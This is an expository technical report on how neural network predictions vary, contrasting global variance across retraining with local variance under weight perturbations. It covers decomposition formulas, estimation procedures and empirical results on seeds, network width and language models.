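# Local and Global Prediction Variance in Deep Networks

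## Two questions about how a prediction can vary

Prediction variance measures how much a neural network's output for a given input varies under random changes to either its training or the trained network itself. Researchers use it to judge how far to trust a prediction, to explain why averaging several networks helps, and to check whether a model will still work after its weights are rounded. The term covers two quantities, which can differ by any factor.

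Suppose a network forecasts that tomorrow's electricity demand will be 41 gigawatts. Global variance measures how much this forecast would change if the engineer retrained the network with different random starting values and perhaps another year of data. Local variance measures how much it would change if she disturbed the trained model's weights, for example by rounding them so that the model fits on a cheaper chip. She can infer less about one from the other than she might expect.

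### Training as a random procedure

A neural network is a function f(x; w). The input x may be an image, a sentence or a row of measurements. The weights w are the network's adjustable numbers, from a handful to many billions. The output is a number or a list of numbers, such as one score for each possible class. Training uses a sample S, a set of inputs with their correct outputs (the labels), to search for weights that make the loss small. The loss is a measure of error, such as the mean squared difference between the network's outputs and the labels.

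Training involves randomness at several points. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal et al., 2018) uses one symbol, O, for all of it and treats training as a function from the training set S and O to a set of weights. In this report's notation, w* = A(S, O), where A is the training algorithm, O is the run randomness and w* is the trained solution, so S and O together fully determine w* for a given algorithm.

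The most familiar part of O is the initialisation, the random weights from which training starts. These weights are usually small. PyTorch, a widely used software library, by default draws them with a variance inversely proportional to the width of the layer. The algorithm then repeatedly computes the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

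Computing the gradient over the whole training sample at every step is slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses a different batch, a small random subset of the examples, at each step. Each step therefore follows a noisy estimate of the true gradient, and the order in which the examples arrive becomes part of O. By contrast, the networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) learned from the full training set at each step, so the starting weights were the only random part of the optimisation.

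Dropout deliberately adds randomness by switching off a new random selection of the network's internal units, called a mask, at each training step. This discourages the network from relying too heavily on any single unit. Random cropping or flipping of training images, known as augmentation, also belongs to O.

This matters mainly because the training data generally do not determine the weights of a modern network. An overparameterised network has more weights than it needs to fit its training sample, so many settings of the weights fit equally well, and O determines which of them a run ends at. A model with two weights, f = w₁x + w₂, shows how this happens. Suppose the training sample holds a single example, x = 1 with label 1. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits it perfectly. Gradient descent on the squared error always changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference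 stays fixed. If the weights start at a and b, training ends at w₁ = (1 + a − b)/2 and w₂ = (1 − a + b)/2. The prediction at x = 1 is then 1 in every run. At x = 3 it is 2 + a − b, which varies with the random starting weights, and longer training does not reduce that variation.

### What is random and what stays fixed

Global variance treats the whole training procedure as the random object. For a given input x,

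global variance at x = E ‖f(x; A(S, O)) − f̄(x)‖²,

where E averages over training samples S and run randomness O, and f̄(x) is the mean prediction over all those runs. The input, the architecture and the training recipe stay fixed. One can also hold S fixed and let only O vary, which isolates the effect of the run randomness. In the statistical tradition global variance is one part of a model's expected squared error, next to bias and noise.

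Local variance keeps one trained solution and makes small random changes δw to its weights:

local variance = E ‖f(x; w* + δw) − f(x; w*)‖²,

where E averages over inputs x and over the changes δw. The trained solution w* stays fixed, and with it the S and O that led to it. One can drop the average over inputs and ask about a single x, as the small models below do. The formula measures distance from the model's own undisturbed prediction, so strictly it gives a mean squared change; the two coincide when the disturbances leave the average prediction where it was.

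The effect of a small weight change on the output depends on the output Jacobian J(x), the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. If a weight's entry in J(x) is 10, changing that weight by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.1. For a small change δw in the weights, the output changes by approximately J(x) times δw. This approximation gives a formula for local variance in terms of the Jacobian and the covariance of the noise.

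The explicit contrast between the two quantities comes from *TPV* (Arpit, 2025), a revised version of which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. TPV stands for test prediction variance, Arpit's name for local variance. According to Arpit, existing theory mostly concerns which solution the optimiser finds, whereas much of the noise in practice perturbs a solution that has already been found. His examples include rounding the weights, pruning (removing parts of a network to make it faster), fine-tuning on data with some wrong labels, and the jitter of SGD near the end of training. He therefore considers global variance suited to questions about the learning algorithm, such as its stability and the benefits of ensembling, and local variance suited to questions about the robustness of one particular model.

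The division is useful, but the same source of noise can contribute to both variances, because they differ in what one holds fixed rather than in where the noise comes from. Dropout, for example, is on both of Arpit's lists. During training, the masks help to determine which solution a run reaches, which adds to global variance. Some practitioners also leave dropout on when the finished model makes predictions, and the masks then perturb a fixed w*, which adds to local variance. SGD noise also plays both roles, one early in training and the other late.

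Both definitions also require the user to make a choice. For local variance, the user must choose the size and shape of the noise. Doubling every δw roughly quadruples the result, so a figure reported without its noise level means very little. For global variance, the user must choose what O contains. The experiments in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, show how easily something can be left out of O unnoticed. The random seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the shuffling of the data, so all three runs in each group used the examples in the same order. The paper presents the resulting spread as a lower bound on the full spread. This is correct on average over data orders, but a single order could produce more spread than is typical.

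The variances measured for each source alone do not simply add up to the total. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the run-to-run standard deviation of the loss for a language model with 300 million weights, using five training runs per setting. It was 0.0082 when initialisation and data order both varied, 0.0076 when only initialisation varied and 0.0072 when only data order varied. The sum of the two separate variances is about 1.6 times the variance when both sources varied. Five runs give only rough estimates, but *The FID Lottery* (2026) found the same kind of overlap in an image generator, scored on a standard measure of image quality. Varying only the noise injected at each training step produced 77% of the full standard deviation, varying only initialisation produced 67% and varying only data order produced 51%. The sources apparently interact, so that a new initialisation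 changes how a given data order affects the run, and changing either one is enough to make training reach a different result.

Those figures are a loss and a quality score, which summarize many outputs. Individual predictions can vary more than these summaries do. Two classifiers can each be right on 90% of a test set and still disagree on 20% of it, if they get different examples wrong.

### Why neither variance bounds the other

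Suppose f = wx has a single weight, and training ends near w = +1 or near w = −1 equally often, with a scatter of standard deviation 0.1 around each. At x = 1 the prediction is w. Its mean over runs is 0, a value that almost no run produces. The distance of the two solutions from that mean contributes 1 to the global variance and the scatter contributes 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 1.01. If we instead keep one network, at w* = +1, and add noise δw of standard deviation 0.1 to its weight, the prediction changes by exactly δw, so the local variance is 0.01. Someone who tested only this network would find its prediction steady and would not learn that half of all training runs predict the opposite sign.

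A steeper function can give the reverse case, in which the global variance is zero but the local variance is not. Let f = 10(w − 1) + 1 at the input of interest, and let training return w = 1 every time. Every run predicts 1, so the global variance is 0. But the Jacobian is 10, so weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the output a standard deviation of 1 and a local variance of 1. Retraining would not reveal this sensitivity. Ordinary least-squares regression with a unique solution is one procedure that always returns the same weights when the data stay the same.

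Neither variance is bounded by a constant multiple of the other. If the solutions in the first model are near ±100 instead of ±1, the global variance rises to 10,000.01 while the local variance stays at 0.01. If the slope in the second model is 1,000 instead of 10, the local variance becomes 10,000 while the global variance is 0.

Even within one model, which of the two variances is larger can depend on the input. In the two-weight example above, suppose the starting values a and b are drawn independently with standard deviation 0.5 and the training sample is fixed. At x = 3, the global variance is 0.5, while adding independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each weight gives a local variance of (3² + 1²) × 0.01 = 0.1. At the training input x = 1, the global variance is 0, because every run fits that example, and the local variance is 0.02.

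Trained weights can be far apart without adding to the global variance of predictions. Suppose the model is f = w²x and training again ends at w = +1 or −1. These solutions are as far apart as in the first model, but both give f = x, so only the scatter around each solution contributes to the variance. If that scatter is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, the global variance at x = 1 is 0.0402, and local noise of the same size around either solution gives 0.0403. Real networks have many such symmetries. For example, exchanging two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function.

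A control experiment in *The FID Lottery* illustrates this at full scale by repeating training 24 times with the same initialisation, data order and training noise. The parallel hardware sums numbers in a varying order, and the resulting tiny rounding differences still drove the final weights about 5 to 6% of their norm apart, and 33% in one run. Yet *The FID Lottery* attributes the spread in image quality to the intended random draws, not to these rounding differences.

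### Two older traditions

Before deep learning existed, engineers studied local variance under other names because they were concerned about hardware with imprecise or faulty weights. Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989), in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, introduced faults into the weights of an early type of network after training. Stronger generalisation made the network less sensitive to lost weights but more sensitive to weights stuck at their extreme values, an early sign that robustness depends on the kind of disturbance. Stevenson, Winter and Widrow (1990), in *Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors*, derived the probability of a wrong output as a function of the percentage change in the weights. Piché (1992), in *Robustness of feedforward neural networks*, came closest to the modern definition, giving formulas for the variance of the output error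 under random errors in inputs and weights.

Other researchers used statistics to study the neighbourhood of a single solution. Denker and LeCun, in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, computed the mean and variance of the outputs consistent with the training data, and MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, put error bars on network outputs. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, looked for regions of weight space where the error stays roughly constant as the weights change.

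The retraining approach for neural networks goes back to Geman and colleagues, who wrote the weights as a function of the data set and averaged over all possible data sets of a given size. Only the data were random in their definition. Neal and colleagues added the randomness of optimisation in 2018.

Tibshirani (1996) had compared the two approaches long before that in *A Comparison of Some Error Estimates for Neural Network Models*, which evaluated ways of estimating the standard error of a network's predictions. These included the delta method, which uses the curvature of the loss around a single trained network, and the bootstrap, which resamples the data and trains again. The bootstrap did best, partly because it captured the variation due to the starting weights, which a calculation around one solution does not include.

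A later comparison was less conclusive. In *Confidence Estimation Methods for Neural Networks* (2000), Papadopoulos, Edwards and Murray checked how often the true value fell inside intervals meant to contain it 95% of the time. The bootstrap and one of the linearised Bayesian methods came closer to 95% than the other methods on two of three artificial data sets, though the bootstrap's intervals consistently contained the true value too often. Other methods did better on the third set and on measurements of paper curl from a mill. The comparison did not cleanly separate local from global variance, because every method used a committee of 20 networks and even the linearised methods included the spread between the committee's members in their total variance.

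## Measuring variance by training again

Anyone with enough computing power can measure global variance directly by training the network many times and comparing the predictions. The hard parts are choosing what to vary between runs and having the computing power for enough of them. A short derivation shows how a prediction's variance contributes to its error and what to average over to measure that variance.

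### How variance enters the error

Take one input x and let y be its label, which may differ between examples with the same x. Write g = E[y | x] for the mean label, f for the prediction of one training run and f̄ for the mean prediction over all runs. The error of a single run is the sum of three differences:

y − f = (y − g) + (g − f̄) + (f̄ − f).

Squaring this gives three squares and three cross terms, and the cross terms all average to zero. The difference y − g has mean zero and does not depend on the training run, because the test example played no part in training. The difference f̄ − f has mean zero by the definition of f̄, and g − f̄ is a constant. This leaves

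E(y − f)² = E(y − g)² + (g − f̄)² + E(f − f̄)²,

or expected squared error = noise + squared bias + variance. Noise is the variation in the labels that no function of x can predict. Squared bias is the error that would remain if one could average the predictions of infinitely many runs. For a network with several outputs one adds up the terms over the outputs, and researchers usually also average over many test inputs.

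The size of each term depends on whether we average over training samples S alone, as Geman and colleagues do, or also over the run randomness O. Some theoretical papers use a narrower average, called fixed design, which keeps the training inputs the same and varies only the noise in their labels. Variation due to the choice of inputs then counts as bias, so the variance is smaller and the squared bias larger, but the total error is the same.

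### Separating the data from the seed

Neal and colleagues split the variance further, using a standard identity called the law of total variance. Let m(S) = E[f | S] be the mean prediction over all runs on one training sample. Then f − f̄ = (f − m(S)) + (m(S) − f̄), and the cross term again averages to zero, because f − m(S) has mean zero for every S. Therefore

Var(f) = E_S[Var_O(f | S)] + Var_S(m(S)).

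The term E_S[Var_O(f | S)] is the optimisation variance, the average spread between runs on the same data. The term Var_S(m(S)) is the sampling variance, which measures how much the prediction would still change with the data after averaging out all the randomness between runs.

Suppose an engineer trains her electricity model on two data sets with two seeds each. The first data set gives forecasts of 40 and 42 gigawatts, and the second gives 43 and 47. If these four runs were the only possible ones, the variances within the data sets would be 1 and 4, and the optimisation variance would be their average, 2.5. The mean forecasts for the two data sets are 41 and 45, so the sampling variance, which is the variance of these means, would be 4. The total is 6.5, which is also the variance of the four forecasts around their mean of 43.

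Averaging over S before O would generally split the variance differently, which matters when researchers try to attribute the variance peak near the interpolation threshold to a single cause.

### Estimating the terms

In practice the runs are a small sample from a huge number of possible ones, and the procedure has to allow for this.

1. Draw K training samples of the same size.
2. Train M networks with different seeds on each sample, and record their predictions on the test inputs.
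3. Compute the variance of the M predictions for each sample, dividing by M − 1. The average over the K samples estimates the optimisation variance.
4. Average the M predictions for each sample and compute the variance of these K averages, dividing by K − 1. Subtract the optimisation variance divided by M. The result estimates the sampling variance.
5. Subtract both variances from the mean squared test error. Squared bias and noise remain.

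The subtraction in step 4 is necessary because an average over M seeds still contains 1/M of the optimisation variance. If the engineer treats her four forecasts as a sample, the optimisation variance is 5 and the variance of the two averages is 8. The corrected sampling variance is therefore 8 − 5/2 = 5.5. With few networks, this corrected estimate can be negative.

Step 5 cannot separate bias from noise, because the mean label g is unknown for real data. Neal and colleagues use the observed labels in place of g, which amounts to assuming the labels contain no noise.

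Step 1 causes the most trouble. Artificial data can be sampled as often as needed, and Geman and colleagues drew 100 new samples for one experiment. But real data usually comes as a single data set, and both common ways to make several from it distort the result.

The bootstrap draws n examples with replacement from the n available. Each bootstrap sample omits about 37% of the examples and repeats others, so each network trains on fewer distinct examples, which tends to raise the variance. But any two bootstrap samples share about 40% of the original examples, and all of them come from the same data set, so they only roughly approximate new samples from the population.

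The alternative is to split the data into parts that do not overlap and train a network on each. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* and obtained an unbiased estimate of the variance, but for networks trained on only a fraction of the data. Splitting 50,000 images in half measures how much networks trained on 25,000 images vary, and Yang and colleagues found that both bias and variance rise as the training sets shrink. More parts give more networks to compare but leave less data for each. Repeating the split at random and averaging the results makes the estimate steadier, but it is still an estimate for networks trained on the smaller sets.

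### Losses other than squared error

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. Its expected value also splits exactly into a bias and a variance, but around a different centre, which is the geometric mean of the runs' probabilities for each class, rescaled so that they add up to 1. The variance is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from this centre to the individual runs, where KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.

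For example, with two classes, one training run might give the correct class a probability of 0.9, and another, equally likely run might give it 0.1. The geometric mean across the runs is 0.3 for each class, which normalises to a centre of 0.5. The expected loss of 1.20 splits into a bias of 0.69 and a variance of 0.51. Yang and colleagues had a limited number of networks, so they could not obtain an unbiased estimate. Their estimate understated the variance and overstated the bias, but it improved as they added random splits.

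The 0-1 loss, which counts mistakes, is less intuitive because variation between runs can reduce it. If 60% of runs choose the wrong class for an image, the majority vote is wrong every time, while a single run is wrong only 60% of the time. Variation therefore helps on this image, but it hurts on images that most runs classify correctly. Squared error is still informative about classifiers because, as Neal and colleagues proved, the classification error is at most four times the expected squared error.

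*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) applies the cross-entropy split to a single fixed model without retraining it, averaging over differently worded prompts and randomly sampled answers.

### Variance and network size

Geman and colleagues used these ideas in 1992 to ask how large a network should be. They took 1,200 handwritten digits, flipped each pixel with probability 0.2 to make the task harder, and kept half for testing. For most network sizes, they trained 50 networks, each on 200 digits chosen from the other half. They concluded that "bias falls and variance increases with the number of hidden units", and the trade-off between the two became standard in textbooks.

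Their data did not fully fit this conclusion. The variance dipped for the largest networks, which they attributed to incomplete convergence and perhaps to stopping training early. The largest network had 24 hidden units and about 6,400 weights, for only 200 training examples. The dip may have been an early sign of what happens in overparameterised networks, although the early stopping makes this hard to tell.

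Neal and colleagues returned to the question in 2018 with networks that had a single hidden layer of up to thousands of units. They used three image data sets (MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10), a version of MNIST with only 100 training examples, and a regression task of fitting 80 noisy points from a sine curve. At each width, they trained 50 networks on bootstrap samples without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation, and generally continued long after the networks fitted their training data perfectly. Bias and variance both fell as the networks became wider on all five tasks, though on the 100-example task the bias fell steadily only when they tuned the step size for each width.

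They then trained 100 networks per width, using 10 seeds for each of the two averages in the law of total variance. In the overparameterised range, the optimisation variance shrank with width, while the sampling variance rose slowly and levelled off. So the wide networks varied less mainly because the seed mattered less, and most of their remaining variance came from the data.

A linear model with N weights and m training examples shows how this can happen. Keep the training inputs fixed and let the label noise have variance σ². If N is at most m, the average variance at the training inputs is σ²N/m, which grows with the number of weights as the classical view predicts. If N is larger than m, gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that the training inputs span and leaves the rest of the initialisation untouched. The variance at an input x is then

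v‖P⊥x‖² + σ² xᵀΣ⁺x,

where v is the variance of each starting weight, P⊥x is the part of x outside the span of the training inputs, and Σ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the sum of xxᵀ over the training inputs. In the two-weight model of the previous section, the training input is (1, 1) and the new input is (3, 1), counting the constant as an input. This gives P⊥x = (1, −1), with squared length 2. Multiplying by v = 0.25 gives the variance of 0.5 found there.

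Common initialisations make v proportional to 1/N, so the seed's contribution shrinks as N grows, as long as the inputs do not grow too. The noise term, averaged over the training inputs, stops growing once N exceeds m. That average does not cover new inputs, where the variance can be much larger. Neal and colleagues needed strong assumptions to prove that the effect of initialisation fades in real networks. In particular, they assumed that training leaves the weights unchanged along some directions in weight space and always reaches the same point along the others.

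Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that variance first rises and then falls as a network gets wider. They trained a ResNet34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 at widths from an eighth of the standard width to four times it. At each width they split the data in half three times and trained a network on each half, six in all. The bias fell steadily and was much larger than the variance, so the total error fell throughout. They pointed out that the plots of Neal and colleagues show the same rise and fall in variance. The two papers therefore agree that variance falls with width among wide networks, and the rise that Geman and colleagues described does exist among small ones.

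Depth had a different effect from width. Yang and colleagues compared ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers and found that deeper networks generally had lower bias and higher variance, although the variances differed by only about 0.01. When they tested on blurred or otherwise corrupted images, bias and variance both rose, and bias accounted for most of the extra error.

### Stable accuracy, unstable predictions

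Researchers often retrain a model only to see how much its accuracy changes. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2024) examined what such changes mean by training small ResNets 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the mean accuracy was 94.42% and the standard deviation was 0.149 percentage points. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points, which is enough to make some seeds look better than others.

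Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, so their advantage on the first half was almost entirely luck with particular images.

To see why, let εᵢ be the fraction of runs that misclassify image i. If the errors on different images vary independently from run to run, the variance of the accuracy on n test images is

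(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This shrinks towards zero as the test set grows. Each run gets different images wrong, but the number of errors hardly changes. In one example from Jordan's data, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did.

Any variance above the formula's value indicates real differences in quality between runs. Jordan subtracted that value from the observed variance, with a small correction for the size of the test set, to estimate how much accuracy varies on the underlying distribution. The standard deviation was 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the standard deviation on the test set. When networks were trained for only four passes, it was 0.52 points, close to the 0.56 on the test set, so some of those networks really were better than others. Jordan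 also found real differences when fine-tuning BERT-Large, an early language model, and when the test images came from a different distribution.

Individual predictions varied more than accuracy did. Jordan's figures imply that εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) averages about 0.021, so exactly one of two runs is right on about 4% of the images, even though their accuracies typically differ by only 0.2 points.

These unstable predictions occur mostly where the average prediction is also poor. In *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models*, Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) computed squared bias and variance separately for each test image. Their ImageNet experiment used 20 ResNet-50 networks with different initial weights and bootstrap samples. On correctly classified images, the two were roughly equal. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line relating them explained at least 97.7% of the variation in four combinations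 of network and data set. On misclassified images, squared bias was usually larger. The smallest networks did not show this alignment, even though bias and variance averaged over all images followed the same curves as in Yang and colleagues' work.

Bias and variance can thus trade off as a network's size changes and still rise and fall together across images. Chen and colleagues explain this alignment partly by calibration, meaning that the network's probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose every run gives its answer a probability of 1, and on a group of two-class images 90% of runs choose class A. Each image then has a variance of 0.18, summed over both outputs. If 90% of these images belong to class A, the squared bias is 0.02 for those and 1.62 for the rest, which averages to 0.18. Calibration in this example makes squared bias and variance equal on average but not for each image,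 so it cannot fully explain the close match in the data. Chen and colleagues also derive an approximate match from neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's last-layer features to cluster tightly by class.

### Seeds in language models

Recent experiments with language models show the same contrast between scores and individual answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to Pythia, an open family of language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed changed the initialisation and how documents were grouped into batches, but the text corpus stayed the same, so the spread between runs reflects run randomness alone.

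Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in the loss during training. The answers to individual questions were much less consistent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, reached only about 0.5 between runs with different seeds by the end of training. If the answers were spread evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two runs gave the same answer to 62.5% of questions.

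Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the ten seeds through training and measured the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The models' predictions became more alike until about step 256, while the models were learning how common each token is. The predictions then diverged until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context, even though the loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as different from each other as they had started. Predictions of rare tokens and of nouns, verbs and adjectives differed most.

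One of those five seeds was an outlier at 410 million weights. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) shows that both outliers lie unusually far from the other runs, and leaves them out of its averages. Fehlauer and colleagues included one, which probably made the largest models look less alike than they normally are. Agreement may therefore increase with size more strongly than they reported.

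The seed can still affect results in models with billions of weights, but how much depends on the benchmark. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights, even when the data order was fixed and only the initialisation changed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training first on artificial symbol sequences improves a model with 3 billion weights. The average benchmark score rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with three seeds, so a single run would have led to the same conclusion. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

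Few of these experiments vary the data itself. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) comes closest, using one seed to select the training documents and another for training. With randomly selected documents from one source, the standard deviation across three selection seeds was 0.26 points at 1.34 billion weights and 0.45 at 3.33 billion. Across three training seeds, it was 0.41 and 0.09, respectively. The training seed stayed fixed while the selection seed changed, so these results don't separate the two terms of the law of total variance. Estimating the sampling variance would require averaging over several training seeds for each selection of documents.

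Fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns a specific task from a smaller data set, can be less stable. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, yet pairs of models gave different answers to 5% of the questions. On COPA, a small test of causal reasoning, the standard deviation was almost 13 points and pairs disagreed on nearly a third of the questions. The figures for the MRPC task, the paper's main example of hidden disagreement, cannot be right as printed. Zhou and colleagues report about 90% accuracy but say that pairs of models were both correct on only 52% of examples. Two models with 90% accuracy must both be correct on at least 80%.

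*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a case where Jordan's explanation does not apply. It fine-tuned a model repeatedly by training a small set of added weights, and tested it on 1,000 questions. The spread between seeds was about twice the error expected from the choice of questions. Independent errors cannot produce this, because the variance they cause never exceeds the sampling variance of a test that size. If the two figures are on the same scale, some of these runs produced better models than others.

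### The cost in training runs

The full procedure needs K × M networks for each architecture or size compared. The number of networks researchers have been able to train has varied greatly.

| Work | Networks trained | What changed between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Geman and colleagues | 50 for most sizes | Choice of 200 digits, starting weights |
| Neal and colleagues | 50 per width, then 100 | Training sample and seed |
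| Yang and colleagues | 6 per width in the main experiment | Half of the data used, seed |
| Jordan | 60,000 per training length | Seed |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 10 per size | Seed |
| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* | 3 per method | Seed |

The number of runs needed depends on the quantity measured. For a single number with a roughly normal distribution, such as a benchmark score, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from R runs is √(2/(R − 1)), which is 100% for three runs, 71% for five and 20% for 50. A variance averaged over many test inputs needs fewer runs because the errors at different inputs partly cancel. This is why Yang and colleagues could use so few networks. When they repeated the measurement on two separate portions of the data, the variances differed by only about 3%.

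Training a large language model even a handful of times can be too expensive. *ReScraper* (2026), which compares methods of cleaning web text, trained models with five seeds per method only at its smallest size, 400 million weights. The difference between two methods was about three times the standard deviation between seeds, but the paper did not test whether the spread is similar at larger sizes.

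*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes substituting the standard deviation of the benchmark score over the last few saved checkpoints of a single run, which requires no extra training. However, these checkpoints share an initialisation and almost the same sequence of data, so their spread does not measure how far apart separate runs would end. It can also be too large. In the experiment with artificial symbol sequences, the gain had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across checkpoints, while the gains from the three seeds were within 0.2 points of each other.

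## Measuring variance around one trained model

Estimating local variance requires only one trained network. One can estimate it from its definition by adding random noise to the weights many times. When the noise is small, a formula gives nearly the same value and separates what depends on the network from what depends on the noise.

### The trace formula

For a network with p weights and one output, the weight change δw is a column of p numbers, and J(x) is a row of p derivatives, evaluated at w*. The formula follows in four steps.

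1. Replace the network near w* by its tangent: f(x; w* + δw) ≈ f(x; w*) + J(x)δw.
2. Subtract the undisturbed prediction and square the difference. This gives (J(x)δw)² = δwᵀJ(x)ᵀJ(x)δw.
3. Rewrite the square as a trace. The trace of a matrix, Tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries, and Tr(AB) = Tr(BA). A single number is its own trace, so the square equals Tr(J(x)ᵀJ(x) δwδwᵀ).
4. Average over inputs and over weight changes. If the noise does not depend on the test input, the two averages separate.

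The result is

local variance ≈ Tr(H_eff C), with H_eff = E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] and C = E[δwδwᵀ].

For a network with several outputs, J(x) has one row per output and the formula gives the sum over outputs.

Arpit uses this expression to treat several kinds of noise together, but its single-input version, J(x)CJ(x)ᵀ, is older. In *Asymptotic Prediction Error Variance for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020), Malmström, Skog and colleagues derived it with control engineers' methods for fitting models of physical systems, and credited papers from the 1990s.

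The j-th diagonal entry of H_eff is the average squared change in the output per unit change in weight j, and the off-diagonal entries show whether increasing two weights moves the output in the same direction. H_eff depends on the trained weights and the inputs, but not on labels. The diagonal entries of C give the size of the noise in each weight, and its off-diagonal entries show whether the changes in different weights are correlated.

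Suppose a model has two weights and H_eff = diag(4, 0.01). The squared sensitivity of its predictions is then 400 times as large for the first weight as for the second. The three covariances below all have trace 0.02, so the weights move the same average squared distance in each case.

| C | Local variance |
|---|---|
| diag(0.01, 0.01) | 0.04 + 0.0001 = 0.0401 |
| diag(0.02, 0) | 0.08 |
| diag(0, 0.02) | 0.0002 |

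The local variance changes by a factor of 400 when the noise changes direction but not size. It also depends on how the changes in different weights are correlated. In the model f = w₁x + w₂ from the first section, J is (1, 1) at x = 1. Noise of variance 0.01 in each weight gives a local variance of 0.02 if the two changes are independent, 0.04 if they are always equal, and 0 if they are always opposite. A network's local variance is therefore defined only for a specified C.

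### Rounding and SGD noise

The simplest case is rounding every weight to the nearest multiple of a step Δ, which leaves an error between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 in each weight. Arpit treats these errors as independent and uniformly distributed over that interval, so each has variance Δ²/12. C is then Δ²/12 times the identity matrix, and the local variance is (Δ²/12) Tr(H_eff). Removing one bit of precision doubles Δ and therefore quadruples the variance.

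This result also has a form that uses the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves around w*. Let the loss be L = (1/2n) Σ rᵢ², where rᵢ = f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ is the residual on training example i. Differentiating twice gives

∇²L = (1/n) Σ JᵢᵀJᵢ + (1/n) Σ rᵢ∇²f(xᵢ; w).

The first sum is H_eff computed on the training inputs. The second is small if the residuals are small and the network's second derivatives are not too large. If the training inputs can also stand in for test inputs, a condition that a later section takes up, then

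local variance under rounding ≈ (Δ²/12) Tr(∇²L).

The factor ½ in the loss matters because the Hessian would be twice as large without it. The uniform model of the errors is accurate only when the step is small compared with the spread of the weights. With a very coarse step, most weights round to zero, and the error in each is minus the weight. Rounding a given network to the nearest multiple of the step always gives the same result, so the formula describes an average over errors of this kind, not the one error that the engineer will get.

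SGD noise takes more work because training itself produces C. Near a minimum the full gradient is approximately Hδw, where H is the Hessian of the loss. With learning rate η and batch noise ξ, one step of SGD gives

δwₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH)δwₜ − ηξₜ.

After enough steps the jitter settles, and C is the same before and after a step. If Σ is the covariance of the batch noise, this requires

HC + CH = ηΣ + ηHCH.

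For a small learning rate, Arpit drops the last term. Taking the trace of both sides then gives Tr(HC) = (η/2) Tr(Σ) without solving for C.

It remains to find Tr(Σ). The gradient on example i is rᵢJᵢᵀ. For batches of b examples drawn with replacement, Σ is 1/b times the covariance of these gradients:

Σ = (1/b) [(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ²JᵢᵀJᵢ − ggᵀ],

where g is the full gradient. Arpit drops ggᵀ for large n because it carries a factor of 1/n². That is a weak reason, because the factor multiplies a double sum with n² terms. A better one is that g vanishes at a minimum. Finally, he assumes that the squared residuals have a common mean σᵣ² and are unrelated to the size of the Jacobians. Then Tr(Σ) ≈ (σᵣ²/b) Tr(H_eff), and replacing H_eff by the Hessian gives

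local variance under SGD noise ≈ (ησᵣ²/2b) Tr(∇²L).

Doubling the learning rate doubles this variance, and doubling the batch size halves it. If Σ is proportional to H_eff as a whole matrix, not only in its trace, then C = (ησᵣ²/2b)I solves the equation for C once the small term is dropped. SGD noise is then isotropic (the same size in every direction), like rounding noise, which is why the two lead to the same trace.

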